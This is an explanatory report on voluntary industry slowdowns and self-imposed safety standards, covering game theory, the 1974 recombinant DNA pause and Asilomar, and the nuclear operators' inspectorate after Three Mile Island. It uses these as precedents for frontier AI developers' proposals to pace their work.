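# Voluntary Industry Slowdowns Before Binding Safety Rules: the Record in Biotechnology, Nuclear Power, Aviation and Pharmaceuticals

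## What a voluntary slowdown is and why rival firms agree to one

Firms and researchers in dangerous industries have sometimes held back before any law required it. In 2026 the frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, began to discuss doing the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress and common safety standards, and the heads of its rivals OpenAI and xAI agreed. Commentators looked for precedents. David Victor, a professor of public policy at UC San Diego, offered nuclear power as a hopeful one in the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026). Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* was gloomier. It cited the Boeing 737 Max, where pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the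 aircraft's limitations. Both commentaries concern whether firms keep promises of restraint once doing so costs them money.

### Slowdowns, safety bars and how they end

A voluntary slowdown is a decision by firms or researchers to stop, delay or limit an activity that the law allows. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company wanted the time to guard the model against theft and to make it follow human intentions more reliably. Amodei said no incident had forced the decision.

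A safety bar is a minimum standard that firms agree to meet before or during an activity. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American reactor operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which experts from each company inspected the other companies' plants. The operators accepted these inspections and the cost of fixing the problems inspectors found, but they did not agree to build or run fewer reactors.

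A slowdown directly delays a firm or reduces its output, while the effect of a standard depends on what it demands, and a firm that already meets it may lose nothing. A strict standard can also slow a firm down, since a firm that falls short has to wait until it passes, which may take longer than six weeks. Amodei's proposal combines the two. He wants developers to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have.

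Commitments of either kind can end in codification, lapse or substitution. A commitment is codified when all or part of it becomes a binding rule, meaning a law, regulation, licence condition or funding condition that an authority can enforce. It lapses when it expires, or is abandoned or neglected, and no binding rule takes its place. Substitution is the use of a commitment to avert or replace a binding rule. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gives an example of what she takes to be substitution, writing that Meta began self-governance initiatives around 2018 which in practice seemed "more intended to forestall government scrutiny".

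Substitution is the hardest of these to prove, because it requires showing that legislators would have passed a law if the industry had not made the commitment. Some commitments have also not ended; the nuclear institute, for example, is almost fifty years old and still carries out inspections.

Three questions serve for every case, from genetic engineering in the 1970s to AI now:

- What did the firms or researchers give up?
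- Who could see a breach, and who could punish it?
- Did the commitment become law, lapse, or take the place of a law?

### The gain from breaking away

Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), described the developers' problem using a puzzle from game theory. Everyone may be safer if all developers slow down together, but any developer that slows down alone risks losing to the rest. A small example with invented numbers shows why this keeps firms from slowing down and what would change that.

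Suppose two firms each choose whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, each earns 4, because they spend less, have fewer accidents and keep their market share. If both race, each earns 2. If only one races, it earns 5 and the other earns 1.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm slows** | 4 | 1 |
| **Firm races** | 5 | 2 |

*Earnings of the firm choosing between the rows.*

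If the firm expects its rival to slow down, it gets 5 by racing and 4 by slowing down. If it expects the rival to race, it gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. Racing is therefore better by 1 whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by slowing down. A sincere promise to slow down does not change these payoffs.

The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, makes a common complaint about the AI developers' appeals: "It is their company. They could just stop." A firm in the example could stop alone, but it would fall from 2 to 1 while its rival rose from 2 to 5.

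A penalty can make slowing the better choice if the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the sanction, exceeds the 1 that a firm gains by racing. Suppose the chance of detection is one half and the sanction is 3. The expected penalty is then 1.5, so racing brings 3.5 instead of 5 against a slow rival and 0.5 instead of 2 against a racing rival. Slowing is now the better choice in both columns. If only one breach in ten is detected, the sanction has to be larger than 10, which is more than twice what the firm could earn in the best case. A voluntary body will rarely be able to impose the large sanctions that weak monitoring requires.

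Repetition can do the same work without any outside punisher. Imagine that the two firms face this choice period after period, and that a single breach ends cooperation for good, so that both race ever after. Write δ for the present value of 1 earned in the next period. A firm that breaks away gains 1 now and then loses 2 in every later period, since it earns 2 where it would have earned 4. Those losses add up to 2δ/(1 − δ) in present value. Slowing holds as long as

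2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, which means δ ≥ 1/3.

A firm should keep to a slowdown agreement if it values the next period at least a third as much as the present one. Most businesses easily meet that condition, which makes cooperation look fairly robust.

The result assumes, however, that the rival sees every breach. If the rival discovers a breach only with probability q, and cannot infer it from its own earnings, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + 2q). The firm then has to value the next period at least half as much as the present one if the chance of discovery is one in two, and at least five sixths as much if the chance is one in ten. Amodei seems to have this weakness in mind when he calls evaluators with employee-like access the key step for verifying any commitment on pace.

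A second, less often stated assumption is that the future looks like the present. If a firm could gain a permanent lead by racing alone for one period, it would keep earning 5, and its rival could never bring it back down to 2. The firm would then race however patient it was. How far AI developers can cooperate depends a good deal on whether they believe a brief lead in their own race would become permanent.

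The numbers may also understate the payoff to a firm that slows alone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a firm seen to act responsibly attracts staff, and sometimes customers and good press, and that competitors copy its practices once they start losing recruits over them. He calls this a race to the top. In the example, this advantage would raise the 4 and the 1 in the upper row, and if it were worth more than 1, there would be no dilemma. His evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and he concedes that the effect is stronger for a company that already leads. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after it announced its delay. One morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors do not always punish restraint.

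### Where a penalty could come from

Rival firms that agree to slow down may not be free to sign a contract with damages for breach, as firms in most trades would to bind each other. Lawyers at Holland & Knight warn in *AI Pacing Agreements* that American competition law could treat such a deal as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing legal exemptions only partly cover it.

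Legal suspicion of these agreements is reasonable because the payoffs above could equally describe a price-fixing ring. The table doesn't show whether the firms earn 4 through fewer accidents or through weaker competition. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that pacing weakens competition and will help established companies at the expense of newcomers. A firm may want both fewer accidents and weaker competition, which is one more reason to ask what each party gave up.

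Without contracts, the penalty has to come from somewhere else, and writers on self-regulation usually name a handful of sources.

One reason rival firms agree to slow down is shared reputation. In an interview for KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, Victor said that nuclear companies came to see their industry as no more viable than its worst performer, so each had an interest in policing the rest. Suppose each racing firm has a one-in-ten chance of causing an accident that sets every firm in the industry back by 5, an average loss of 0.5 each. Racing still leaves a firm better off by 0.5, instead of 1, because it bears only its own share of the damage. Its rival bears the other 0.5. Shared reputation therefore gives the rival a good reason to pay for inspections, but it does not stop the racer unless somebody acts on that reason.

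The shadow of regulation is the credible prospect that government will impose rules if the industry does nothing. Victor thinks that fear of disaster and of more onerous regulation motivates self-regulating industries more than altruism does. Because the threat applies to the whole industry, a single firm may hope that the others will behave well enough to keep the government away. The threat also works only while people believe it, and Victor suspects that AI's biggest problem may be that the American government can no longer credibly threaten to step in. A firm that slows down to avoid a law also intends from the start for the slowdown to substitute for that law.

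Firms need the approval of gatekeepers such as insurers, funders, journals and large customers, and a gatekeeper can hurt one firm without hurting the others. Jia Yuan Loke's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* mentions pharmaceutical companies that used their purchasing power to press makers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers. A buyer can take its business elsewhere without going to court, and the supplier that refused to screen bears the loss. This pressure has little effect on a supplier that can do without the buyer's business.

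When an industry has few firms, somebody is more likely to notice a breach, although the small number does not itself punish the firm responsible. When Loke looked at synthetic DNA, four companies held 80% of the market. Competitors in a small field also know what to look for, and Victor credits much of the nuclear institute's success to the industry supplying the best experts. However, the number that matters is how many firms could race, which may be larger than the number that signed, because a firm can defect by staying outside an agreement as well as by breaking it. The economist Christian Catalini made that objection to the AI developers' appeals when he asked why China would wait for American laboratories.

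### Earlier attempts to compare cases

Loke's study, written during a summer fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk and published by the Center in April 2021, is one of the few to ask when such efforts come about. It examines self-governance, which Loke defines as private actors coordinating on problems not obviously related to profit, with little involvement from governments or standards bodies. This definition covers both slowdowns and safety bars.

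He collected 20 leads by searching the internet, skimming the literature and asking colleagues, and spent an hour or two on each. He then scored every lead 5, 3 or 1 on three criteria that he thought characteristic of AI development: whether private actors led the effort, whether the risk fell on third parties, and whether the case concerned a technology. The first and third criteria counted double. Seven cases looked similar enough to pursue, but he dropped one, the creation of an American air commerce law, because he found too little about it, leaving six.

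Loke judged two of the six the most successful. In 1939 and 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and others worked to keep nuclear research out of German hands, and in 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California to set terms for research on recombinant DNA. Across the cases he found five factors that seemed to make an effort more likely:

- **Salient risk.** Szilard's campaign succeeded as the war and the German threat became more serious. Efforts in nanotechnology, where the danger stayed abstract, failed.
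- **The threat of government action.** A large motive at Asilomar was to avoid regulation by outsiders. Loke found no such threat behind Szilard's campaign.
- **A small field.** Szilard could contact many of the influential physicists in person.
- **Support from gatekeepers.** Journals helped to withhold sensitive physics papers. Synthetic biologists had no comparable backing, and their effort failed.
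- **Support from credentialed scientists.** Enrico Fermi's reluctant decision to suppress a result was one turning point for the physicists. Unanimity was not necessary, since James Watson and other well-known scientists opposed the Asilomar recommendations.

Loke also noted that governments usually stepped in afterwards. The National Institutes of Health codified the Asilomar recommendations by making them conditions of funding. For synthetic DNA, the US health department published its own document after the industry's two private standards, and Loke found it weaker than either.

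He calls his ratings highly subjective, notes that many of the cases come from biotechnology, and says that he is not a historian and is wary of inferring causes from a sequence of events. No single factor was decisive. Two further cautions seem warranted. He started from efforts that people actually made, so his list cannot show how many industries had the same factors and did nothing. Scientists also led both of his best cases, and they had no product on the market and no shareholders to answer to. Homeland Security News Wire makes the same distinction, writing that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but "commercial rivals rarely hold back". The factors that helped physicists in 1939 may matter much less where companies profit from racing.

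In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) studied only two industries, both commercial. They drew four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, using regulatory documents, expert assessments, industry reports, incident statistics and case histories. They used these lessons to make two recommendations for national regulators and five for industry consortia, including the Frontier Model Forum, which AI developers set up to work on safety. Because they chose sectors where consortia had been key to improving safety, their study is useful for learning how a good consortium works but is a poor basis for estimating how often consortia fail. Airlines and reactor operators also answered to government regulators throughout, so their voluntary schemes added to binding rules already in force.

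## Recombinant DNA: the pause of 1974 and the companies that followed

Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting pieces of DNA from different organisms and joining them. A bacterium that takes up the joined DNA copies it each time it divides, and can sometimes make the protein the added gene codes for, such as human insulin.

Unlike airlines and reactor operators, the biologists who learned to join DNA in the early 1970s had no regulator for this work, so their early restraint was voluntary. Within a few years companies were using the same techniques under much the same safety standard. The case gives some idea of how well a promise made by scientists holds once there is a product to sell.

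### The letter of July 1974

In 1972 Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford made a recombinant molecule containing DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer. The next step was to put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) recounts that another scientist, Bob Pollack, raised concerns, and that Berg decided against this step after talking with colleagues and friends.

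At a conference in 1973, Herbert Boyer described a method that made it far easier to join DNA from any two organisms. Scientists soon began requesting plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry new genes into bacteria. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some of them planned to do the tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. Berg recalled being "really shocked".

Scientists at the 1973 conference had voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy gave the job to a committee under Berg. In July 1974 the committee published a letter in the journal *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974). Berg, David Baltimore and nine others asked scientists throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiment:

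- giving bacteria a resistance to antibiotics or an ability to make toxins that their strain did not already have, or combining resistances to medically useful antibiotics in a way not found in nature;
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

The committee was more lenient about joining animal DNA to plasmids. Many animal cells contain sequences that also occur in tumour viruses, so the committee wanted scientists to weigh such experiments carefully, but did not ask them to stop.

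The signatories admitted that they were judging potential risks with little data on actual ones, and that the pause would postpone or perhaps end some worthwhile research. They could not enforce the pause. They asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, to consider setting up a committee to write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early in 1975.

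Grace and the National Library of Medicine, in *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, both write that scientists universally observed the pause, although many had protested it. The letter did not provide for inspections, so "universally" probably means that nobody reported a breach.

Even so, the claim is believable. The pause was narrow enough that a biologist could tell from a few lines whether it covered an experiment, and it left plenty of other recombinant work open. It lasted only seven months before the promised meeting. A laboratory that broke it might have gained a few months on its rivals, but academic scientists benefit from a lead by publishing, which would have revealed the violation. Nobody had a product to lose either, because the technique still had no practical application in 1975.

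### Asilomar's four grades

The meeting took place at Asilomar in February 1975, with about 150 scientists and a few lawyers and journalists. The participants agreed to replace the pause with safety requirements, under which most of the work should go ahead behind suitable barriers. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

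They relied on physical containment, such as filters and air locks, and on biological containment, the use of bacteria and plasmids that cannot survive or spread outside the laboratory. Each grade added to the precautions of the one below.

| Grade | Expected danger | Physical containment | Biological containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Small, and possible to assess accurately | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking; prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
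| Low | New kinds of organism, but unlikely to cause more disease or behave differently in nature | No pipetting by mouth; laboratory staff only; safety cabinets for work that throws up droplets | Existing plasmids and hosts until safer ones become available |
| Moderate | A significant potential for disease or ecological disruption | Gloves; filtered vacuum lines; air pressure kept below that outside | Hosts and plasmids that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
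| High | Potentially severe harm | Air locks; changes of clothing; showers; treatment of exhaust air and waste | Rigorously tested hosts and plasmids that cannot spread |

A search for the insulin gene shows how the grades worked. A biologist looking for that gene in a rat in 1975 might have cut the rat's DNA at random, put the fragments into bacteria and searched for the right one. She would not have known what the other fragments contained, and the DNA of warm-blooded animals may include hidden viruses that can infect people. Berg and colleagues therefore assigned such searches to the moderate grade and required weakened bacteria as the host.

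Once she had isolated the gene and knew its function, she could move down to the low grade with ordinary plasmids if she could judge the DNA non-toxic. That judgement might be difficult, because "toxic" included any substance that might upset an animal's metabolism if a microbe living inside the animal produced it. Insulin lowers blood sugar, so it could arguably count as toxic if a gut bacterium made it.

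The scientists also agreed to defer work with toxin genes and with the DNA of highly dangerous microbes. They deferred experiments with more than 10 litres of culture when the product was potentially harmful. Work with the same insulin gene could therefore require moderate or low containment, or be deferred, depending on what the biologist knew about the gene and how much of the bacteria she wanted to grow.

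The weakened bacteria did not yet exist in usable form, although Berg and colleagues expected them soon, so some experiments that Asilomar allowed still had to wait. This may be why accounts differ about when the pause ended. Grace dates the end to the conference, whereas Irving Johnson, who ran research at the drug company Eli Lilly, wrote in *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983) that the moratorium lasted two years, until NIH issued its guidelines.

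Grace records that James Watson, Stanley Cohen and Joshua Lederberg voted against the organisers' document. Watson and Cohen had signed the letter seven months earlier.

### The NIH guidelines and a breach in San Francisco

NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee turned the Asilomar report into detailed guidelines, which NIH issued on 23 June 1976. They governed research that NIH supported (NIH, *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines*, 1976). Other federal agencies soon required their own grant-holders to comply, and according to the National Academies, the guidelines eventually bound every institution that received any federal funding.

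The guidelines were not a law, but an agency could enforce them against anyone it funded, as *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Judith Johnson, 1982) explained to Congress. The commitment therefore became a binding rule for universities within two years of the letter.

Within a year of that rule taking effect, a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, broke it. Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich cloned the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified, and his colleague Peter Seeburg used the same plasmid to clone the gene for rat growth hormone. On 19 March Ullrich destroyed his insulin bacteria on the advice of his laboratory chief, William Rutter, who had discussed the matter with a deputy director of NIH. Ullrich then repeated the work with a plasmid that NIH certified on 18 April.

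Rutter and his fellow laboratory director Howard Goodman announced the result at a press conference on 23 May, five weeks after the certification, and did not mention the earlier attempt. The speed made other scientists suspicious. In October, The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that the Californian researchers had admitted breaking the rules, and that a Harvard group was taking much longer over similar experiments. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, had learned of the affair from a reporter at *Science*, although one of his deputies had known about it in the spring. Senator Adlai Stevenson's subcommittee questioned officials about it that November.

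The physical danger seems to have been slight. The certified replacement was technically inferior to the forbidden plasmid and, by one account, less safe. The episode is more useful as evidence about how violations are detected. Publication was a good check on a pause that ruled out whole experiments, because it shows what a laboratory made. It is a much weaker check on a safety standard, because the finished result does not show which plasmid the laboratory used. In this case no inspector was involved, and the suspicion came from rivals who had a sense of how long the work should take.

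### Why the guidelines did not reach the companies

A company that took no federal money could have ignored the guidelines lawfully, as far as NIH was concerned. Other agencies had powers that might have filled the gap, but Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, in *Regulation of Genetic Engineering*, found that those powers fitted the new methods badly:

- The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could insist that a drug be safe for patients. It probably could not use its factory rules to protect workers, neighbours or the environment.
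- The Department of Labor could act against recognised hazards or significant risks, which left out purely hypothetical ones.
- The Environmental Protection Agency had authority over "chemical substances" and could not decide whether a living organism was one. In December 1977 its administrator told Stevenson that Congress had surely not meant to include all living things. Two weeks later the agency published a rule stating that the definition did not exclude life forms.
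- The health department had wide powers to prevent the spread of disease. Two environmental groups petitioned it in November 1976 to use them on recombinant DNA, and it declined.

A later report to Congress, which Fogelman quotes, concluded that no statute gave any agency express jurisdiction over commercial biotechnology. Most of the laws that might have applied required some evidence of danger. The scientists had acted in 1974 because nobody yet had such evidence, so voluntary standards were almost the only kind available for companies.

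### The 10-litre limit and the race for insulin

NIH dealt with the gap by inviting companies to comply voluntarily. A firm could submit its projects to the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which reviewed them much as it reviewed the work of grant-holders. NIH could withdraw grants from a university that defied the committee, but it had no comparable sanction against a company without a grant.

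The 10-litre limit was the restriction that mattered most commercially. At Asilomar the scientists had applied it only to potentially harmful products, but in practice it also covered insulin. Ten litres is plenty for an experiment but far too little for commercial production. Genentech's *Cloning Insulin* illustrates the scale with the example of Eli Lilly, which extracted insulin from pigs and cattle, needed 8,000 pounds of pancreas for each pound of the drug, and would have required 56 million animals a year to meet growing American demand.

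Genentech, a small start-up with no income, was the first company to make human insulin in bacteria. Its competitors included university groups at Harvard and San Francisco, according to the National Academies' *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995). Genentech's scientists used genes that chemists built from scratch, so they did not have to search through random animal DNA, the step that put a rat experiment into the moderate grade. As a private firm, Genentech also had more legal freedom than its academic rivals. It is hard to tell how much either advantage helped it win.

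*Research, Development, Production, and Safety of Biosynthetic Human Insulin*, by the Lilly scientists Chance and Frank, gives the dates of the drug's development. Genentech's researchers obtained about 20 billionths of a gram of insulin on 24 August 1978, and the next day the company agreed with Lilly to commercialise it. In the summer of 1979 the two firms were still running repeated 10-litre batches to collect a few milligrams. Lilly received the committee's permission for 150 litres on 5 October 1979. It completed its first 40,000-litre run in July 1981, and American regulators approved the drug in October 1982.

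Lilly thus waited a little over thirteen months from the first insulin to permission for a larger tank. The limit may have delayed the company by less than that, since its chemists spent some of the time improving how they joined insulin's two protein chains. Still, Lilly accepted an awkward restriction during a commercial race, though no law required it to.

Lilly also took precautions unrelated to volume. It made insulin's two chains in separate batches of bacteria and joined them afterwards. Chance and Frank give several reasons, including that neither chain is active alone, so no microbe in the tanks was making working insulin. According to the FDA's history of the drug, Lilly's bacteria also had nutritional needs too specific for them to survive outside the laboratory.

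Opponents of the committee's permission cited NIH experiments in which recombinant molecules had survived for four days in sewage and the human gut. They argued that larger volumes made an accident more likely and that somebody should study large-scale production before the committee exempted anyone from the limit.

It is unclear how typical Lilly was. Judith Johnson wrote in 1982 that most industries had decided to comply. Her judgement is useful because she was writing at the time and from outside the industry, but "most" leaves room for exceptions, and she cited no inspections of firms. The detailed account of good behaviour comes from Lilly's own employees. If another company had quietly grown 50 litres for a product less well known than insulin, there would be little record of it.

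### Why a company would ask permission it did not need

Lilly's caution makes more sense given that it could not sell insulin without the FDA's approval. The agency had decided to treat any drug made with recombinant DNA as new, even if it was identical to one already on the market. Although the FDA did not enforce the NIH guidelines, its power over approval gave Lilly good reason not to start a quarrel with government scientists over safety.

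Firms also faced pressure from the courts. If an engineered microbe had injured somebody, the Office of Technology Assessment expected a judge to look first to the NIH guidelines as the standard of proper conduct. A firm that had ignored them would almost surely have been found negligent, provided that the victim could prove the rest of the case. Tracing an illness to a particular escaped microbe might be close to impossible, although an engineered organism might be so unusual that its source would be obvious.

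The government also offered faster patent processing to applicants who certified that they complied with the guidelines. *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*, the federal document describing the offer, acknowledges that no statute allowed the government to impose the guidelines on privately funded institutions. A few months' advantage at the patent office could be valuable to competing applicants. The requirement was loose, however, because applicants could certify compliance "in whole or in part".

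Finally, companies had to consider Congress. Irving Johnson of Lilly was a witness in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), the record of hearings on what to do about the technique. A firm that flouted the guidelines that year would have given supporters of legislation their best argument.

### The bills that failed and the rules that loosened

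Congress seriously considered regulating recombinant DNA research in 1977 and 1978. Members introduced bills that ranged from a ban on all the research until its risks had been assessed to licensing for scientists and laboratories. Judith Johnson counted four committees that held extensive hearings. One bill in each chamber got through full committee, but neither reached a floor vote.

In January 1980 Stevenson proposed a much milder bill, which would have required companies and others outside the guidelines only to notify the health department of their genetic engineering. Congress took no action on that either, so the federal government had no power to demand even a list of who was doing what.

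Some states and towns went further. The best known is Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, which made its own rules for the research. Because states and cities have a general power to protect health and safety, a local ordinance could bind a company that had never applied for a grant.

Many of the scientists believed that their restraint had helped prevent a federal law. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) reports that scientists count the avoidance of strict regulation among Asilomar's successes, and it cites Berg himself. Participants could be expected to make that claim, though, and legislators may instead have lost interest because the danger appeared smaller while they were still considering the bills. By 1978 NIH had concluded that its original guidelines were unnecessarily restrictive.

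NIH then relaxed the guidelines repeatedly. In January 1980 it lowered the requirements for many experiments with K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80% of studies. It lowered other requirements in November, and in July 1981 it exempted most research with K-12 altogether. By 1982, according to Judith Johnson, many people believed that the early estimates of risk had been exaggerated. Grace adds, as a reason for thinking so, that DNA often moves between different organisms in nature, which scientists did not know at the time of Asilomar.

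In April 1981 Allan Campbell and Baltimore, who had signed the letter and helped to organise Asilomar, proposed relaxing the guidelines further by turning them into a voluntary code with no penalties. In February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH money.

The absence of accidents is good evidence that the ordinary experiments were safe. It is weaker evidence that the precautions worked, since harmless experiments would have caused no accidents without them. It also means that companies were never tested on whether they would keep to 10 litres for five years with a finished drug to sell. The volume limit constrained them while insulin was still experimental, and the committee had begun to lift it by the time Lilly was ready for large tanks.

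For companies, the commitment continued but never became law. In 1984 the staff of a House subcommittee urged the advisory committee to stop reviewing projects that received no NIH money, but the guidelines still had a section on voluntary compliance ten years later (Federal Register, 1994). NIH still maintains the guidelines (NIH, 2024), although Grace found that by 2015 they placed few constraints on recombinant research.

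### The complaint that experts defined the problem

Asilomar has a reputation as the model of responsible science. Blue and Hogan, examining a later set of principles for AI, argue that it was also a way for experts to keep control. The scientists defined the problem as how to stop microbes escaping from laboratories, which they were well placed to solve, and then presented the public with the solution.

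The record supports the charge that the discussion was narrow. Grace confirms that the organisers explicitly excluded human genetic engineering and military uses of the technique. Blue and Hogan draw on Ben Hurlbut, who holds that people in a democracy should shape a technology through a shared view of the public good, and that those who stand to profit should not decide alone. Some participants did stand to profit. Boyer and Cohen, who both signed the letter, later received the first biotechnology patent.

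Asilomar had gaps even in its scientific expertise. Irving Johnson complained that the biologists from government and universities included few specialists in infectious disease or large-scale fermentation, the people who knew most about how germs spread and how factories contain them. Johnson worked in industry and was partly arguing for more industry representation, but his complaint is hard to dismiss given that the scientists had set a 10-litre limit on cultures.

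Berg replied that the meeting succeeded because its narrow agenda focused participants on plausible risks that technical experts could do something about. He has a point about the pause. Scientists could agree to defer work on certain plasmids for seven months, and everyone knew what keeping the promise meant. A promise not to misuse genetics would have been impossible to check, and four days would not have been enough to agree on its terms.

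His reply does not explain why the same experts should have decided which questions came next. NIH did open the process somewhat by taking public comments on the first guidelines. From 1978 it also had to publish proposed changes at least 30 days before the committee discussed them in open session. In December 1978 it added fourteen members to the committee, six of whom were not biologists. These reforms gave outsiders a say in how strict containment should be, but the critics' main objection still stands because the excluded subjects were not put back on the agenda.

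In 2000 many of the original organisers met again, joined by philosophers, historians, lawyers and officials. According to Blue and Hogan, the group concluded that the old model no longer suited biotechnology. Disputes over genetically modified food in the 1990s had shown that assurances about containment did not settle commercial and ethical objections. Powerful businesses had also given the scientists conflicts of interest that undermined their claim to govern themselves. Researchers still used the model for later pauses, including those on bird flu experiments and heritable genome editing.

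## Nuclear power: the operators' own inspectorate after Three Mile Island

Unlike the biologists of 1974, who held back before anyone was harmed, American reactor operators organised themselves only after an accident. In March 1979, mechanical failures and a poor emergency response led to a partial meltdown in one reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency*, calls it the worst commercial nuclear accident in American history, although its effects on health nearby were very minor.

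The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), stopped licensing new reactors for a time. The companies had no choice about this, so it was not a voluntary slowdown. Companies also cancelled many reactors themselves, but they did so to cut their own losses. James Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, counts 237 orders between 1965 and 1978 and 97 cancellations, which cost billions of dollars. Before the end of 1979, the companies jointly founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and opened their plants to its inspectors.

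### Why every operator joined

The nuclear industry set up INPO after a recommendation by the Kemeny Commission, the panel President Carter appointed to investigate the accident, according to Claims Journal. The commission could not make the companies obey a private body, so its recommendation alone does not explain why they did.

The best-known explanation comes from Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews and described safety practice before the accident as appalling. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* explains that Rees's title refers to industry leaders' belief that a disaster at one plant would seriously damage all the others. Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal that the industry knows "we sink or swim together".

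The operators also shared the cost of accidents under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability. If an accident at one plant costs more than its own insurance covers, they all contribute. Jack Devanney, who writes a newsletter on nuclear power, argues that this made the operators insurers of each other. The law was in force before 1979, so it cannot by itself explain why they set up the inspectorate when they did. Devanney says the operators understood what the law meant only after Three Mile Island.

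Even so, each company would have gained most by staying out while the others submitted to inspection. Ellis, who once ran INPO, says the founders dealt with this by issuing an ultimatum that every operator had to join. He also credits the leadership of W. S. Lee, an executive at Duke Power. Devanney adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to buy insurance. All 26 American nuclear utilities were members when Ellis spoke in 2015, and their dues funded the institute.

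### From the visit to the ranking

INPO keeps its evaluations confidential, so outsiders rarely see how one works. An exception is Peach Bottom, a plant with two working reactors in Pennsylvania, which the Philadelphia Electric Company ran. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote a private letter to the company's board and attached several years of evaluation papers. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded them to the NRC, and they are now public. Together with later accounts, they show how an evaluation proceeds:

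1. INPO sends a team that includes peer evaluators, experienced people on loan from other operators. They watch the staff at work and compare what they see with written performance objectives. The industry helps to write these objectives and can read them beforehand, so Ellis calls the exercise an "open book quiz".
2. The evaluators record each weakness with a recommendation, and note whether an earlier team found the same thing. At Peach Bottom in December 1985 they wrote that managers did too little daily monitoring and coaching of staff, and linked this to a finding from 1984.
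3. INPO presents the results to the chief executive at an exit meeting. Subjective judgements, for example that managers tolerate poor work, stay out of the written report, but INPO's representative may pass them to the chief executive separately.
4. INPO gives the plant an overall grade. In the 1980s the lowest was 5, or "marginal".
5. A plant with a low grade gets a follow-up visit from a smaller team, and INPO may bring forward its next full evaluation.
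6. At a yearly conference, in a closed session, the chief executives see the plants ranked from best to worst.

Chief executives have to attend the meeting on plant evaluations, and those with poor grades have to explain to the others what went wrong and how they will fix it. Morris said that he always knew what was happening at his company's two reactors, knew less about its coal plants, and returned calls from INPO's chief executive immediately. Privacy probably helps, because an evaluator can be blunter in a report that no journalist or litigant will read, and an executive can admit more to colleagues than to the public. It also means that people who live near a plant cannot find out its grade.

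Embarrassment is easy to ignore if it has no consequences, so the link to insurance matters. As a condition of cover, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the utilities' mutual insurer, required Philadelphia Electric to let INPO send NEIL every evaluation report. Philadelphia Electric instructed INPO to do so in November 1984. Ellis lists insurance rates among the things that hold operators to account, and Decker and Rauhut (2016), in *The Quest for Nuclear Security Standards*, also connect good INPO ratings with incentives. None of them gives a figure for the saving, so it is hard to tell whether a bad grade costs an operator a significant sum.

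If a chief executive will not act, INPO can take the matter to the company's board, and then press the company to show INPO's findings to the NRC. INPO cannot fine an operator or close a reactor.

### Peach Bottom

INPO went through nearly all of these steps with Philadelphia Electric. In December 1984, INPO's fourth evaluation of Peach Bottom found clear evidence of decline. INPO's representative told the chief executive, James Everett, that managers and supervisors were unwilling to confront or correct poor work. The people running the plant believed head office might overrule them if they enforced high standards.

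INPO came back early, in December 1985. Pate wrote to Everett that standards were "unacceptably low" and gave the plant a 5. He found the company's managers so defensive at the exit meeting in January 1986 that he sent another letter about it. In March operators mishandled the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction, and Pate went to Philadelphia to complain privately that the company had not trained them on similar mistakes made elsewhere. In June the NRC fined the company $200,000 for errors by four licensed operators and criticised the operating staff's complacency. INPO evaluated the plant again in October, found some improvement and gave it a 4.

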